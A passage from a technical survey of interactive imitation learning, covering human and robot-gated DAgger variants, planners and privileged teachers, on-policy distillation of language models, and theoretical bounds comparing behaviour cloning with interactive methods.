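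Taking over also has drawbacks. The human has to watch the whole time, including long stretches that produce no labels, and the method is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly. It also doesn't meet all the requirements of DAgger's proof, because nobody labels the states between the learner's mistake and the takeover. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* adds that a long takeover may move a robot far from the states its own policy would reach. Some newer systems therefore let the expert feel the robot's motion through force feedback and add small corrections while the policy keeps running. This keeps the data close to the learner's states, but the expert has to adapt to the policy.

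### Calling the person only when needed

One person can't watch a whole fleet of robots closely enough to know when each needs help. In robot-gated methods, a program decides when to call. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use two signals:

- *Novelty.* Several policies learn from different samples of the same data. If they propose very different actions in a state, the state is probably unfamiliar.
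- *Risk.* A network estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal from the current state. A robot can be in a familiar state and still be likely to fail, for example when it is about to fit a ring over a peg.

The user chooses how often the robot should call the human, say on 1% of steps, and the program sets both thresholds from the scores of earlier states. The human then keeps control until the robot's proposed actions agree with the human's and the estimated risk is low.

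In a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 73 of 100 tests without help, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behaviour cloning. With either of its two signals removed, it succeeded in 49. In successful training attempts, ThriftyDAgger interrupted the human less often than HG-DAgger (0.88 times per attempt against 1.49) but needed more than twice as many human actions (43.6 against 20.3). These extra labels may account for some of its higher success rate.

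Interruptions matter when the person has other work. Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session on average, and the supervisors found 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, an earlier robot-gated method, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and the supervisors found 20.9 pairs. With HG-DAgger, the robots also completed 5.1 tasks, but the supervisors had no time for cards because they had to watch all three robots.

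Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) report larger savings in labels in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*. Their method, CRSAIL, lets the learner finish an attempt, then measures how far each state lies from the fifth-closest labelled state. It requests labels only for states where this distance exceeds a threshold set once at the start. As the labelled data grows, fewer states exceed the threshold, so CRSAIL requests labels less often. On three simulated control tasks, it used 3.4%, 28.3% and 36.7% as many labels as DAgger. On average, the best policy in each training run matched or beat the expert's reward.

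Part of that reduction in labels comes after the learner has become as good as the expert, because DAgger has the expert label every state until the run ends. For a simulated pushing arm that started with 1,000 labels, CRSAIL needed 260 more to reach the expert's level and DAgger needed 480. The expert was a trained program, which can label an isolated state as easily as any other. A person would have to label single frames from unfamiliar situations without feeling how the machine responds, and Laskey's students had trouble under those conditions.

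According to *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), signals based on the learner's uncertainty may also fail to match the moments when a person would step in, and the scores for dangerous states can fluctuate during training. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, instead use a separate model that estimates from camera images how much of the task the robot has completed. The robot calls for help if its progress drops sharply, as when it lets go of an object, or stalls for a longer period.

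On four real tasks, with a human operating the robot by remote control after each call, the success rates after two rounds of corrections were:

| Task | Before corrections | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

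Diff-DAgger calls for help when the policy's training loss for a proposed action is high. Li and colleagues observe that the two older methods often called for help during attempts that were going well. Reward-DAgger instead waits for signs of failure, so a robot may miss the same grasp for several seconds before it calls for help. This delay makes the method a poor choice where mistakes are hard to undo. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so one attempt changes a figure by 5 percentage points, and many of the differences are small.

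When the robot calls the expert also affects what the labels cover. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had an expert take over a simulated drawer task at six fixed steps and trained a policy on the same number of expert actions for each. The policy succeeded 42% of the time after immediate takeovers and 78% after takeovers at step 80. Labels from an early takeover cover movements the robot already performs well, while those from a late one cover undoing its mistakes. TimelyDAgger adjusts its threshold for calling the expert so that the robot calls earlier next time if the expert's first movement reverses the robot's last one, and later if the expert does what the robot would have done anyway.

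In 12 of 15 simulated settings, late takeovers, triggered by a failure, produced worse policies than whole demonstrations under the new conditions, for the same number of expert actions. The expert in these simulations was a program, and a fixed rule decided when it took over, so an attentive person might do better. Zhao and colleagues also tested TimelyDAgger on a real cable-insertion task, where it outperformed both alternatives, but this is weak evidence because they report selected runs of 30 consecutive trials.

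Even when the call for help is well timed, the human still has to operate the robot. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy-IIL*, give most of that work to an assistant program that learns from one human demonstration. The human steps in only when the task is close to failing. People in their user studies reported a lower workload, and the resulting policies performed about as well as those from standard interactive methods.

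### Why a label can be wrong or useless

Calling on the expert selectively reduces the number of answers needed but does not improve them. How to improve an answer depends on whether the expert doesn't know the right action, knows it but can't express it, or expresses it correctly to a learner that can't use it.

The drone's pilot sometimes did not know the right label, because thin branches were indistinguishable from the background in a picture of 320 by 240 pixels. Hard-to-see obstacles such as branches and leaves accounted for 31.7% of the failures in the park. Slow replay doesn't reveal a branch that the camera missed, but a sharper camera may, and the drone in the dense forest had one. In other cases, the expert can see everything and still not know how to recover. *When and What to Teach* (2026) describes a filter for programs that carry out tasks on websites. Before a program asks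 the teacher for help, the filter uses past results to estimate whether the teacher can solve that kind of failure. *DISEIL* (2026) describes a program that sorts failures into groups and asks the expert for a new demonstration that covers one group, so the expert doesn't have to start from the failed state. Asking for help only because a state is new to the learner can make matters worse, since the states least familiar to the learner may be unfamiliar to the expert too.

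Laskey's students and the drone's pilot often knew what to do but couldn't put it into a number without feeling the machine respond. The sliding line, slow replay, full takeover and force feedback all address this problem. Another approach is to ask for a less exact answer. Liu (2021) tries two such methods in a bachelor's thesis, *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations*. In COACH, the teacher signals only which way the action should change, and a preset constant supplies the amount. That would suit a pilot who knows which way to turn but misjudges how much. It suits a jointed arm less well, because people don't think in terms of the force at each joint. Liu titled one set of arm experiments "Arduous but Fruitless". In TIPS, the teacher indicates the state the machine should reach next, such as a hand closer to a cup, and the program works out an action that would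 get it there.

A correct label is of little use if it depends on something the learner can't perceive. For example, trees outside the camera's narrow view caused 29.3% of the drone's failures in the park. Kelly's human driver could likewise see the whole road, while the learner received seven numbers: the car's position, direction and speed, its distances from the two edges of the lane, and its distances from the nearest obstacle in each lane. Letting the human take over doesn't close this gap, even if the driving feels natural. Ross and colleagues propose giving the drone a wider camera view or a small amount of memory. The alternative is to change the labels, as in coaching, an earlier method mentioned by Laskey and colleagues. In coaching, the expert gives actions that the learner can copy more easily, even if they aren't the best ones. A human coach would need to know what the learner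 can see and learn, as well as how to do the task.

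## When can a program or a stronger model be the expert?

Programs avoid many of the difficulties that people have with labelling. A program can name an action without feeling a joystick respond, and it can label states for hours without breaks. The planner in the Super Mario Bros. experiment labelled about five times as many states per round as the human player did in the racing game. But a program is worth imitating only if it has some advantage over the learner, such as more computing time, better sensors or more training, which someone has to supply.

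### Planners and solvers

A planner simulates the results of many possible actions and picks the sequence with the lowest total cost. It needs a model of how the world responds and a cost function. Imitation can still be useful to an engineer who has both, because a planner is often too slow to run while the machine is operating, or it depends on equipment that the finished machine won't have.

*Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning* (2017) describes a fast off-road car with both problems. Its expert combined satellite positioning and motion sensors, a model of the vehicle, a cost function and a program that searched for the best path. The learner was a neural network that turned the image from one camera and the wheel speeds directly into steering and throttle. The expert's sensors cost more than $6,000 and the learner's less than $500, and the car needed the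 expensive ones only during training.

Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, used optimisation software to teach a network to assign arriving patients to physicians with limited capacity. The software has to solve a large problem for every label, so labelling takes computing time instead of a human expert's time. Stopping the software as soon as its answer was provably within 2% of the best possible cut the computing time roughly in half, and the network learned about as well from these labels as from near-optimal ones.

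### Teachers that see more than their students

A simulator stores the exact position of every car and pedestrian, so a teacher policy can use this information even if the student will have only a camera. In simulated driving, the teacher may get a map of all nearby traffic. For walking robots, it may get the shape of the ground and how slippery it is under each foot, while the student has to infer this from the recent movements of its joints. The student then drives or walks, and the teacher labels each state the student reaches, as in DAgger. A walking teacher is usually trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator, so someone has to write a reward before there is an expert to imitate.

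As with human experts, labels that depend on something the student can't perceive may mislead it. Suppose a car approaches a tall hedge. A teacher that can see through the hedge brakes hard if a child is behind it and otherwise keeps going at full speed. Both situations look the same to the student, so it learns to sometimes brake hard at random. A sensible driver who can't see behind the hedge slows down a little every time, but the teacher's labels never include this.

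Gawas and colleagues observed a similar effect in their scheduling problem. One of their experts knew in advance which patients would arrive, while another planned for several possible futures, as the network would have to. The network consistently learned better policies from the second. Interactive labelling brought meaningful gains mainly with the expert that knew the arrivals, and recorded demonstrations were enough with the others. This is only one scheduling problem, but it suggests that a network can learn better policies from an expert with less information.

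### Search that improves on the learner's own choice

A learner can also supply most of its own expert. In *expert iteration*, a network suggests actions, and a search program explores their consequences and usually finds a better choice. The network then trains to make that choice without searching. The improved network guides the next search, which can find even better choices.

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, works this way. For each board position, its network gives a probability p(a) for every move a and an estimate v of who will win. The program explores 1,600 continuations before each move, and the share of them that begin with a given move becomes that move's label, π(a). If the network gave a move a probability of 0.3 and the search spent 960 of its 1,600 continuations on it, the label is 0.6. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small,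 the training loss for a position is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a),

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The second part is imitation of the search. All the positions come from games the program played against itself, so the search labels the learner's own states.

The search needs no human expert, but it does need the rules of Go, both to look ahead and to decide who won. The final score is a reward, and the search improves as an expert only because the network's estimates of winning improve. A kitchen robot has no equally exact way to test 1,600 sequences of actions before it picks up a glass.

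### A stronger language model as the teacher

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, usually larger model, the teacher. Training the student to predict answers written by the teacher is behaviour cloning. The student learns only from the teacher's text, but when it is used, it has to continue text it wrote itself.

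In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token. This closely matches DAgger. A state is the question plus everything the student has written so far, called the *prefix*. The action is the next token, and the teacher's probabilities for that token are the expert label. The horizon T is the length of the answer, which can be thousands of tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's report *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) names DAgger as an inspiration. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), a theoretical study of imitation, also treats these methods as relatives of DAgger.

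DAgger retrains on all the labels collected so far, whereas on-policy distillation usually makes a small update from a batch of new answers and then discards them. The guarantee from Ross and colleagues could still apply despite this difference, because they proved it for any no-regret learner. But no-regret proofs usually need a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which large neural networks don't have.

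The student's usual goal is to minimise the *reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. If p_S and p_T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v after a certain prefix, the divergence at that point is

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p_S(v) × [log p_S(v) − log p_T(v)], summed over all tokens v.

It is zero when the two agree completely. Training adds it up along the answers that the student writes.

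Suppose the next token can only be "add" or "subtract". The student gives each a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04. This divergence is called "reverse" because it weights the sum by the student's own probabilities, so it penalises the student most for writing things that the teacher would avoid. The forward divergence, which starts at 0.37 in this example, uses the teacher's probabilities as weights and mainly penalises neglecting what the teacher would write.

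Many implementations score only the token the student wrote, using log p_T − log p_S, instead of computing the whole sum. In the example, "add" scores 0.59 and "subtract" scores −1.61. Since the student writes each half the time, the average score is −0.51, which is the negative of the divergence. Thinking Machines Lab uses these scores as per-token rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning software. Each token's reward is its own score and doesn't include the scores of later tokens, so the student can train on unfinished answers.

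The labels are also fast to produce. The teacher can score a whole answer in one pass through its network, but it needs a pass for every token to write one. For human experts, Li and Zhang assumed that a label on request costs at least as much as a recorded one, but when the teacher is a language model, the requested label can take less time.

### What distillation saved, and what the count leaves out

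Thinking Machines Lab took inspiration from a result in the technical report for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The Qwen team started with a model that solved 55.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation, starting from the same model, reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on 400,000 questions with answers written by a larger model, after which the student scored 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using around 77,000 questions, then raised its score to 70%. The table gives the amount of computation in arithmetic operations.

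| Training | AIME 2024 | Teacher's operations | Student's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 400,000 written answers | 60% | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Continue to 2 million written answers | about 70%, extrapolated | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Thinking Machines Lab extrapolated the second row from runs on less data, and estimated that the Qwen team's reinforcement learning would take about the same amount of compute. Distillation takes about one-ninth the compute of continued fine-tuning if the teacher's written answers already exist, and about one-thirtieth if the teacher still has to write them. These figures assume a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the lab used an 8-billion-parameter one, which worked slightly better.

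These ratios leave out the first 400,000 answers, which both sides share as a starting point. Including them reduces the savings to about 3.4-fold and 4.4-fold. The ratios also leave out training the teacher. That omission matters little if a company can download a teacher, but a great deal if it has to make one.

In a second experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen3 base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, using 50 to 100 times less computing. The lab's explanation is that most of the work in reinforcement learning is finding a good strategy, while distillation only has to copy it. But the copy could learn this quickly only because the first model had already done the search, so for someone who needs just one such model, distillation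 adds to the total computing.

The number of questions can be very small. In another run, the student wrote 5,120 answers to one question about a limit, and its AIME score came close to the teacher's. A single question leads to thousands of different prefixes, and the teacher labels all of them.

### When the teacher has seen the answer

In 2026 several groups trained models without a separate teacher. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used one model as both student and teacher. The student is given only the question, while the teacher is also given a correct worked solution and computes probabilities for each token of the student's answer. Like the teacher that can see through the hedge, this teacher has information the student lacks. The teacher's weights stay fixed at their initial values while the student's change.

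On three sets of competition problems, self-distillation raised the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 37.1% to 43.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 37.7%. For models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, self-distillation led by less than one percentage point. These figures are for the best checkpoint of each run. After 100 steps, the two larger self-distilled models were slightly below reinforcement learning's best results. Self-distillation also used far less generated text, with one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per question, compared with eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each for reinforcement learning.

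Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, got the opposite result with five models that reason at length before they answer. All five became less accurate, with the 1.7-billion-parameter model falling from 37.2% to 30.8%. Ordinary on-policy distillation from a larger teacher raised the same model to 39.2%, but the model fell to 35.0% when the teacher also saw the solution.

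Their explanation concerns words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", which often come just before a model checks its work or tries another approach. The ordinary teacher favoured these words at points where the student might correct itself. The teacher that had seen the solution gave them lower probabilities than the student did, since a model that already has the solution has little need to reconsider. Students trained by this second teacher used fewer of these words, even allowing for their shorter answers. They did as well as before or better when answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but worse when they had over 30,000, enough for long checks and second attempts. Showing the teacher only the final answer reduced performance less than showing it the full solution.

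The two studies may disagree partly because Zhao and colleagues switched off the student's long reasoning while it wrote its training answers. When Kaur and colleagues did the same with a 4-billion-parameter model, its accuracy stayed at 59%, compared with 53% when they left the reasoning on. Self-distillation may therefore be safer for short, direct answers than for long reasoning, although the studies also differed in their training losses.

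### Does a label for every prefix mean a good label?

A language model returns probabilities after any text, so it can label any state, as the expert must. But it learned those probabilities largely from text that it or other capable writers would produce, and a weak student's half-finished answer may be nothing like that. A driving expert who sees a car in a ditch tries to name the action that gets it out, whereas a language model may give high probability to the next step of a bad argument because such a text would probably continue that way.

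In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which could solve the problem, correctly gave low scores to the phrases that began the wrong approach. It didn't penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier text. The signal is less clear in other cases. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes how, after a mistaken prefix, the teacher's probabilities split between continuing the mistake and correcting it.

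Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, measured the problem by letting the teacher take over partway through a student's answer. This is the same arrangement as in DAgger's proof. On five sets of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher had these success rates:

| Share of the answer written by the student | Teacher's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
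| 25% | 32.8% |
| 50% | 28.9% |
| 90% | 22.4% |
| All (the student alone) | 12.5% |

More than half of the total loss comes in the first quarter of the answer, so better choices by the student would help most there. Later on, the teacher can do little to correct the attempt. A second teacher lost less, with its score falling from 46.6% to 36.5% after 90% of a student's answer. The experiment didn't test equally long prefixes written by the teacher, so it can't separate the effect of unfamiliar text from the effect of length. A teacher that fails to finish the problem may also still have given some good labels.

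Other measurements agree. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared the teacher's continuations of long student answers with the student's own. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher after 1,000 tokens but only 2 points higher after 16,000. *O²PD* (2026) reports the same decline and also finds that a student succeeds more often when the teacher has written more of the answer. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a marked decline when the student's answer was heading for a wrong result. Its method therefore trains on the whole answer if the student succeeds and only on the opening part if the student fails.

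DAgger gains most from labels on the learner's mistakes, but a language-model teacher may be least reliable on those mistakes. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a student only on problems that it usually or sometimes failed. Accuracy fell in all eight of their main configurations, even as the student's probabilities kept moving closer to the teacher's. The size of the loss is uncertain, because many tests used only 30 problems and the untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7% across runs. A programming error is an unlikely cause, because the same software raised a weaker student's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%.

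A student can agree closely with its teacher and still fail completely. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows a student that got stuck repeating itself while the teacher kept giving the repeated tokens high probabilities, because after enough repetition any language model would predict more of it. Thinking Machines Lab had called the reverse divergence "unhackable", since a low value always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. That is true, but such behaviour can include repetitive nonsense.

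Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, call this *spurious agreement* and identify one cause. If a student almost never writes the token that the teacher prefers, it almost never gets the reward for writing it. In the earlier example, suppose the student gives "add" a probability of only 0.001. "Add" would now score 6.8 instead of 0.59, but the student would write it only once in a thousand attempts. When it did, one update would raise the probability of "add" about a tenth as much as in the original example. Usually the student writes "subtract" and gets a penalty. With a real vocabulary, that penalty shifts probability to other tokens regardless of which ones the teacher prefers. It also affects the rest of the answer, because the same network weights produce every token. In one batch, a single disagreement about whether to end the text accounted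 for 32% of the influence that the 200 selected positions had on one another.

A label can also be wrong merely because the student and teacher divide text into tokens differently. The student may write a valid formatting marker in pieces that the teacher would never use, and get a penalty for each piece. Fu and colleagues raised a student's average score from 36.4% to 40.7% by ignoring such tokens. Comparing the two models on several of the teacher's most likely tokens, instead of only the one the student wrote, raised it to 41.7%. The teacher scored 56.0%.

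Several remedies resemble DAgger's precautions. *Pass the Baton* (2026) lists methods that cut the student's answers short, have the teacher rewrite them, or let teacher and student take turns choosing tokens, much as Ross and colleagues let the expert share control in early rounds. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on 200,000 teacher-written answers, which corresponds to DAgger's first round, and distillation then worked much better. Zhang, Liao and colleagues switch to the forward divergence wherever the student gives too little probability to tokens the teacher prefers.

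*Meet Students Where They Are* instead trains the teacher before distillation. The teacher practises finishing students' partial answers and earns a reward when a program finds the final answer correct. Its success rate when continuing from half of a student's answer rose from 28.9% to 49.9%, although its success rate when solving problems from the beginning fell by 6.6 points. Its student reached 35.3%, compared with 31.5% for a student of the original teacher. When the teacher received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, starting from the bare questions, its student reached 32.0%. These are single runs on mathematics, but they suggest that labelling a student's states is a separate skill from solving problems, and that a teacher may need a reward to learn it.

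When a program uses tools over many steps, even a capable teacher may not know immediately whether an action is right. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) points out that many actions prove right or wrong only later, when a tool returns a result or the whole task fails. DAgger treats every label as correct, so the paper's method first filters out the teacher's errors.

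### The teacher must have something to teach

A higher test score doesn't guarantee that a model is a useful teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues tried two teachers on the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. One had 7 billion parameters and came from the same training process as the student. The other was a copy of the student that had gone through reinforcement learning. The larger teacher scored slightly higher on mathematics than the copy, but the student learned nothing measurable from it. The student made up more than 80% of the difference between its score and the copy's when it learned from the copy. When the larger model taught the copy, the copy lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning.

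The gains from imitating a stronger model often begin with training that model on a reward. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, compared ways to use a limited number of problems with checkable answers. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained directly on the problems with reinforcement learning scored 75.9% on a standard mathematics test. The student scored 79.3% when the researchers instead used the problems to train an 8-billion-parameter teacher with reinforcement learning and then distilled the teacher into the student. Distilling the same teacher without this training produced a worse student than direct reinforcement learning did.

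A model can teach a skill it is better at, even if it is worse than the student in other ways. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on its internal documents, and the model's score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then used the original model as the teacher, because it still followed instructions well, although it knew nothing about the documents. The student's score recovered to 83%, and its knowledge of the documents improved slightly.

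None of these arrangements provides a teacher for a skill that no available model has. Self-distillation can use a worked solution in place of a stronger model, but someone must already have solved the problem.

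## Can a learner manage without such an expert?

Engineers usually train imitators from recordings alone, even though the total error of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the horizon. Foster and colleagues asked whether recordings are really that limited or the older analysis was too pessimistic. They found that, under certain conditions, having an expert who can label any state brings no general advantage.

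### Counting ruined drives instead of wrong steps

Their version of cloning uses the *logarithmic loss*. For each recorded action a in state s, the loss is log(1/π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the probability the learner gave that action. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Language models are trained with the same loss. The sum over a whole drive depends only on the probability that the learner would have chosen every recorded action in that drive, so the loss effectively measures how well the learner fits whole drives.

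Let J now stand for expected total reward, and suppose that the total for one attempt lies between 0 and R. The expert always acts the same way in the same state. The learner chooses among B policies, one of which is the expert's. With probability at least 1 − δ, a policy cloned from n recorded drives then satisfies

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R × log(2B/δ) / n.

The bound depends on the horizon T only through R. For the car that earns a point per step in its lane, R = T = 100. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most about 14,000/n, so 1,400 drives guarantee a score within 10 points of the expert's. Doubling the road's length doubles this bound but would quadruple the older one. If the car earned a single point for arriving, R would be 1 on any road, and the bound would not grow with the road's length.

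The older argument combined two worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose a learner errs on 0.1% of the expert's steps. If its errors are spread out, one per drive, they affect a tenth of all drives. But this policy would disagree with the expert in about 10 of 100 recorded drives, so training would have ruled it out. If the errors all fall in one drive in a thousand, 100 recordings will probably miss them, but only that one drive in a thousand is ruined.

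The proof therefore uses the share of drives that contain at least one disagreement. This share is the same whoever is driving, because an expert and a learner who start in the same place and face the same chance events pass through the same states until they first disagree. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to measure it. The learner scores the same as the expert would on a drive with no disagreement, and at most R less on any other drive. If a learner disagrees with the expert in 2% of drives, its average shortfall on the 100-point road is at most 2 points.

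A learner that minimises its number of wrong actions can get a similar guarantee if it fits every recording exactly. If training stops slightly short of a perfect fit, the remaining error can again be multiplied by a factor of T, which does not happen with the logarithmic loss.

### What an expert on call can and cannot add

Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method can improve on this in general. They constructed tasks with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which a wrong action reduces the total reward by at most 1 if the expert then takes over. After n attempts, any learner's expected shortfall can be proportional to T/n, even if the expert labels every state. For example, suppose a road is foggy from start to finish on one drive in n. If none of the practice drives has fog, the learner never gets to ask the expert about it.

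This equality depends on sharing one set of parameters across all steps. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, log B grows with T, and cloning's bound again grows quadratically. DAgger can then do better, because its bound has the recovery cost u in place of R. Nearly all practical systems share parameters across steps, so Foster and colleagues consider that case more relevant.

The other assumptions matter more in practice. If even the best available policy errs on a small share of steps, the shortfall can again reach that share times R × T. If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and the number of drives needed can grow with T² when R = T. Interaction doesn't, in general, remove the difficulty caused by a partly random expert either.

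In experiments, Foster and colleagues scaled the rewards so that the theory predicts no growth in loss with the horizon. A cloned policy for a simulated walking figure lost about the same at every horizon from 50 to 500 steps. One for the Atari game BeamRider did slightly better at longer horizons. In a simple driving game, losses rose a little with the horizon. They rose more in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, but longer strings of brackets also require a more complex policy. The learners had the same network design as their experts, so they could in principle reproduce them exactly, which isn't assured when the expert is a person.

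### Paying for each label

The comparison changes when the expert's effort is measured by the number of states labelled, as Li and Zhang do. In their method, STAGGER, the current policy makes one attempt, the program picks one state from that attempt at random, and the expert labels it. The learner updates before the next attempt, so each label can influence which state comes up next. When the expert instead labels all T states of a drive at once, the learner gets T labels for the same policy before it can update.

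Leaving out constants, the guarantee for N_ask labels is a shortfall of at most

u × T × log B / N_ask.

At their price of C per label on request, the same budget buys C × N_ask / T recorded drives. Cloning's guarantee is then

R × T × log B / (C × N_ask).

The interactive guarantee is better when C is below the break-even price, R/u. If R = 1,000 and u = 10, that price is 100. Suppose T is also 1,000 and the budget pays for 100,000 recorded pairs, or 100 drives. Cloning's guarantee is then 10 × log B. At C = 30, the earlier guess for a driver who studies single frames, the same budget buys 3,333 labels and the interactive guarantee is 3 × log B. If mistakes are harder to repair and u is ten times larger, the break-even price falls to 10, and labels at C = 30 are too expensive. Because both formulas are upper limits, Li and Zhang claim an advantage only when C is far below R/u.

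Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots, using trained networks as experts and attempts of 1,000 steps. It matched or beat cloning with half as many labels on several of the robots, though the gains were smaller on the two easier ones. For the walking robot, they suggest that asking the expert would still be worthwhile at C = 3, which is far below the guess of 30 for a human labeller. Their comparison also leaves out the effort of making attempts. STAGGER needs one attempt for every label, so 3,333 labels would require 3,333 drives, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a road.

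Recordings and questions can also make up for each other's gaps. Li and Zhang describe a walker on a cliff edge, where a wrong step is fatal. The walker sometimes drifts onto a safe slope, where a wrong step leads to a rest area that it must learn to leave. The expert never enters the rest area, so no recording shows the way out. A learner that only asks questions keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the edge. One that starts with recordings of the edge and then asks about the rest area can match the expert at a much lower total cost. In a simulation with 200 states along the edge, this combination clearly did best when it had 800 recorded pairs. With only 200 pairs, it still had to learn the edge first.

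### When the learner is too small to copy the expert

A small network may be unable to reproduce a large expert's policy. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule, but any deviation is easy to correct at the second step. A cloned policy has to learn the complicated rule, while a policy trained with DAgger can learn the correction instead.

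Viano and colleagues develop this idea into a general method in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* Their learner models how good each action is instead of what the expert does. It uses the expert's *value function*, the Q(s, a) that defined the recovery cost but with rewards instead of costs. Suppose a driver chooses between two equally fast lanes on a whim. To copy the driver, the learner has to predict which lane the driver will pick, but it can get as much reward just by knowing that both lanes are equally good.

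The learner can act in the environment and ask the expert for actions, but it never sees a reward. It has a set of candidate value functions that includes the expert's true one. The method, OVI, builds the policy one step at a time:

1. The policy built so far runs up to the current step, and the expert names an action in each state it reaches.
2. The program finds the candidate value function that most favours the expert's actions over the learner's.
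3. The learner shifts probability towards the actions that this function rates highly, and the program searches again.

After enough repetitions, no candidate value function gives the expert a much higher value than the learner, so the true one doesn't either. As in DAgger's proof, the learner's total shortfall is the sum of these differences over all steps, measured in the states the learner reaches. The number of questions depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, however complicated the expert's policy is. But in the proven guarantee it also grows with T⁵, so doubling the horizon T multiplies it by 32 even if R stays the same.

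This shortcut doesn't work with recordings. Viano and colleagues give a two-step task with three states and two candidate value functions. The learner sees two equally good first actions, but the expert takes only one. If the learner chooses between them at random, it sometimes lands in a state that no recording contains, where it cannot tell which candidate is right. Any policy built from the candidates in this way can lose at least a quarter of a point, however many recordings it has. They also show that for any method that uses only recordings, the number needed can grow in proportion to the number of states, even with just two candidates. On those tasks, OVI needs only one question about a state outside the recordings.

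In the experiments, the experts were networks with two layers of 64 units, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Each method got either 10 recordings or 10 rounds of labels on its own attempts. With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger did well on all four simulated tasks. Both got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI did best at every size and performed well even with 2 units per layer. A value-based method trained on recordings generally deteriorated faster than OVI. DAgger's decline shows that access to the expert isn't enough if the learner tries to copy every action. These were small control tasks, and the experimenters used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all steps. OVI hasn't been tested on a small language model learning from a large one.

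### When actions are continuous

The proof for cloning requires the learner to agree exactly with the expert. That is possible when the expert chooses among nine joystick positions, but a learner that steers 8.01 degrees instead of 8 has already disagreed at the first step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner with n samples of a smooth function can get within about 1/n of it but almost never matches it exactly. Every drive then contains a disagreement, so the bound is useless. How well the learner drives depends instead on whether small differences die out or grow.

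Simchowitz and colleagues study *stable* systems, in which the effect of a disturbance shrinks exponentially with time, like the movement of a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl. Their systems are stable both when left alone and under the expert's control. Even so, they construct tasks in which a learner with an average error of ε on the expert's states has an extra cost of at least

constant × 1.05^T × ε,

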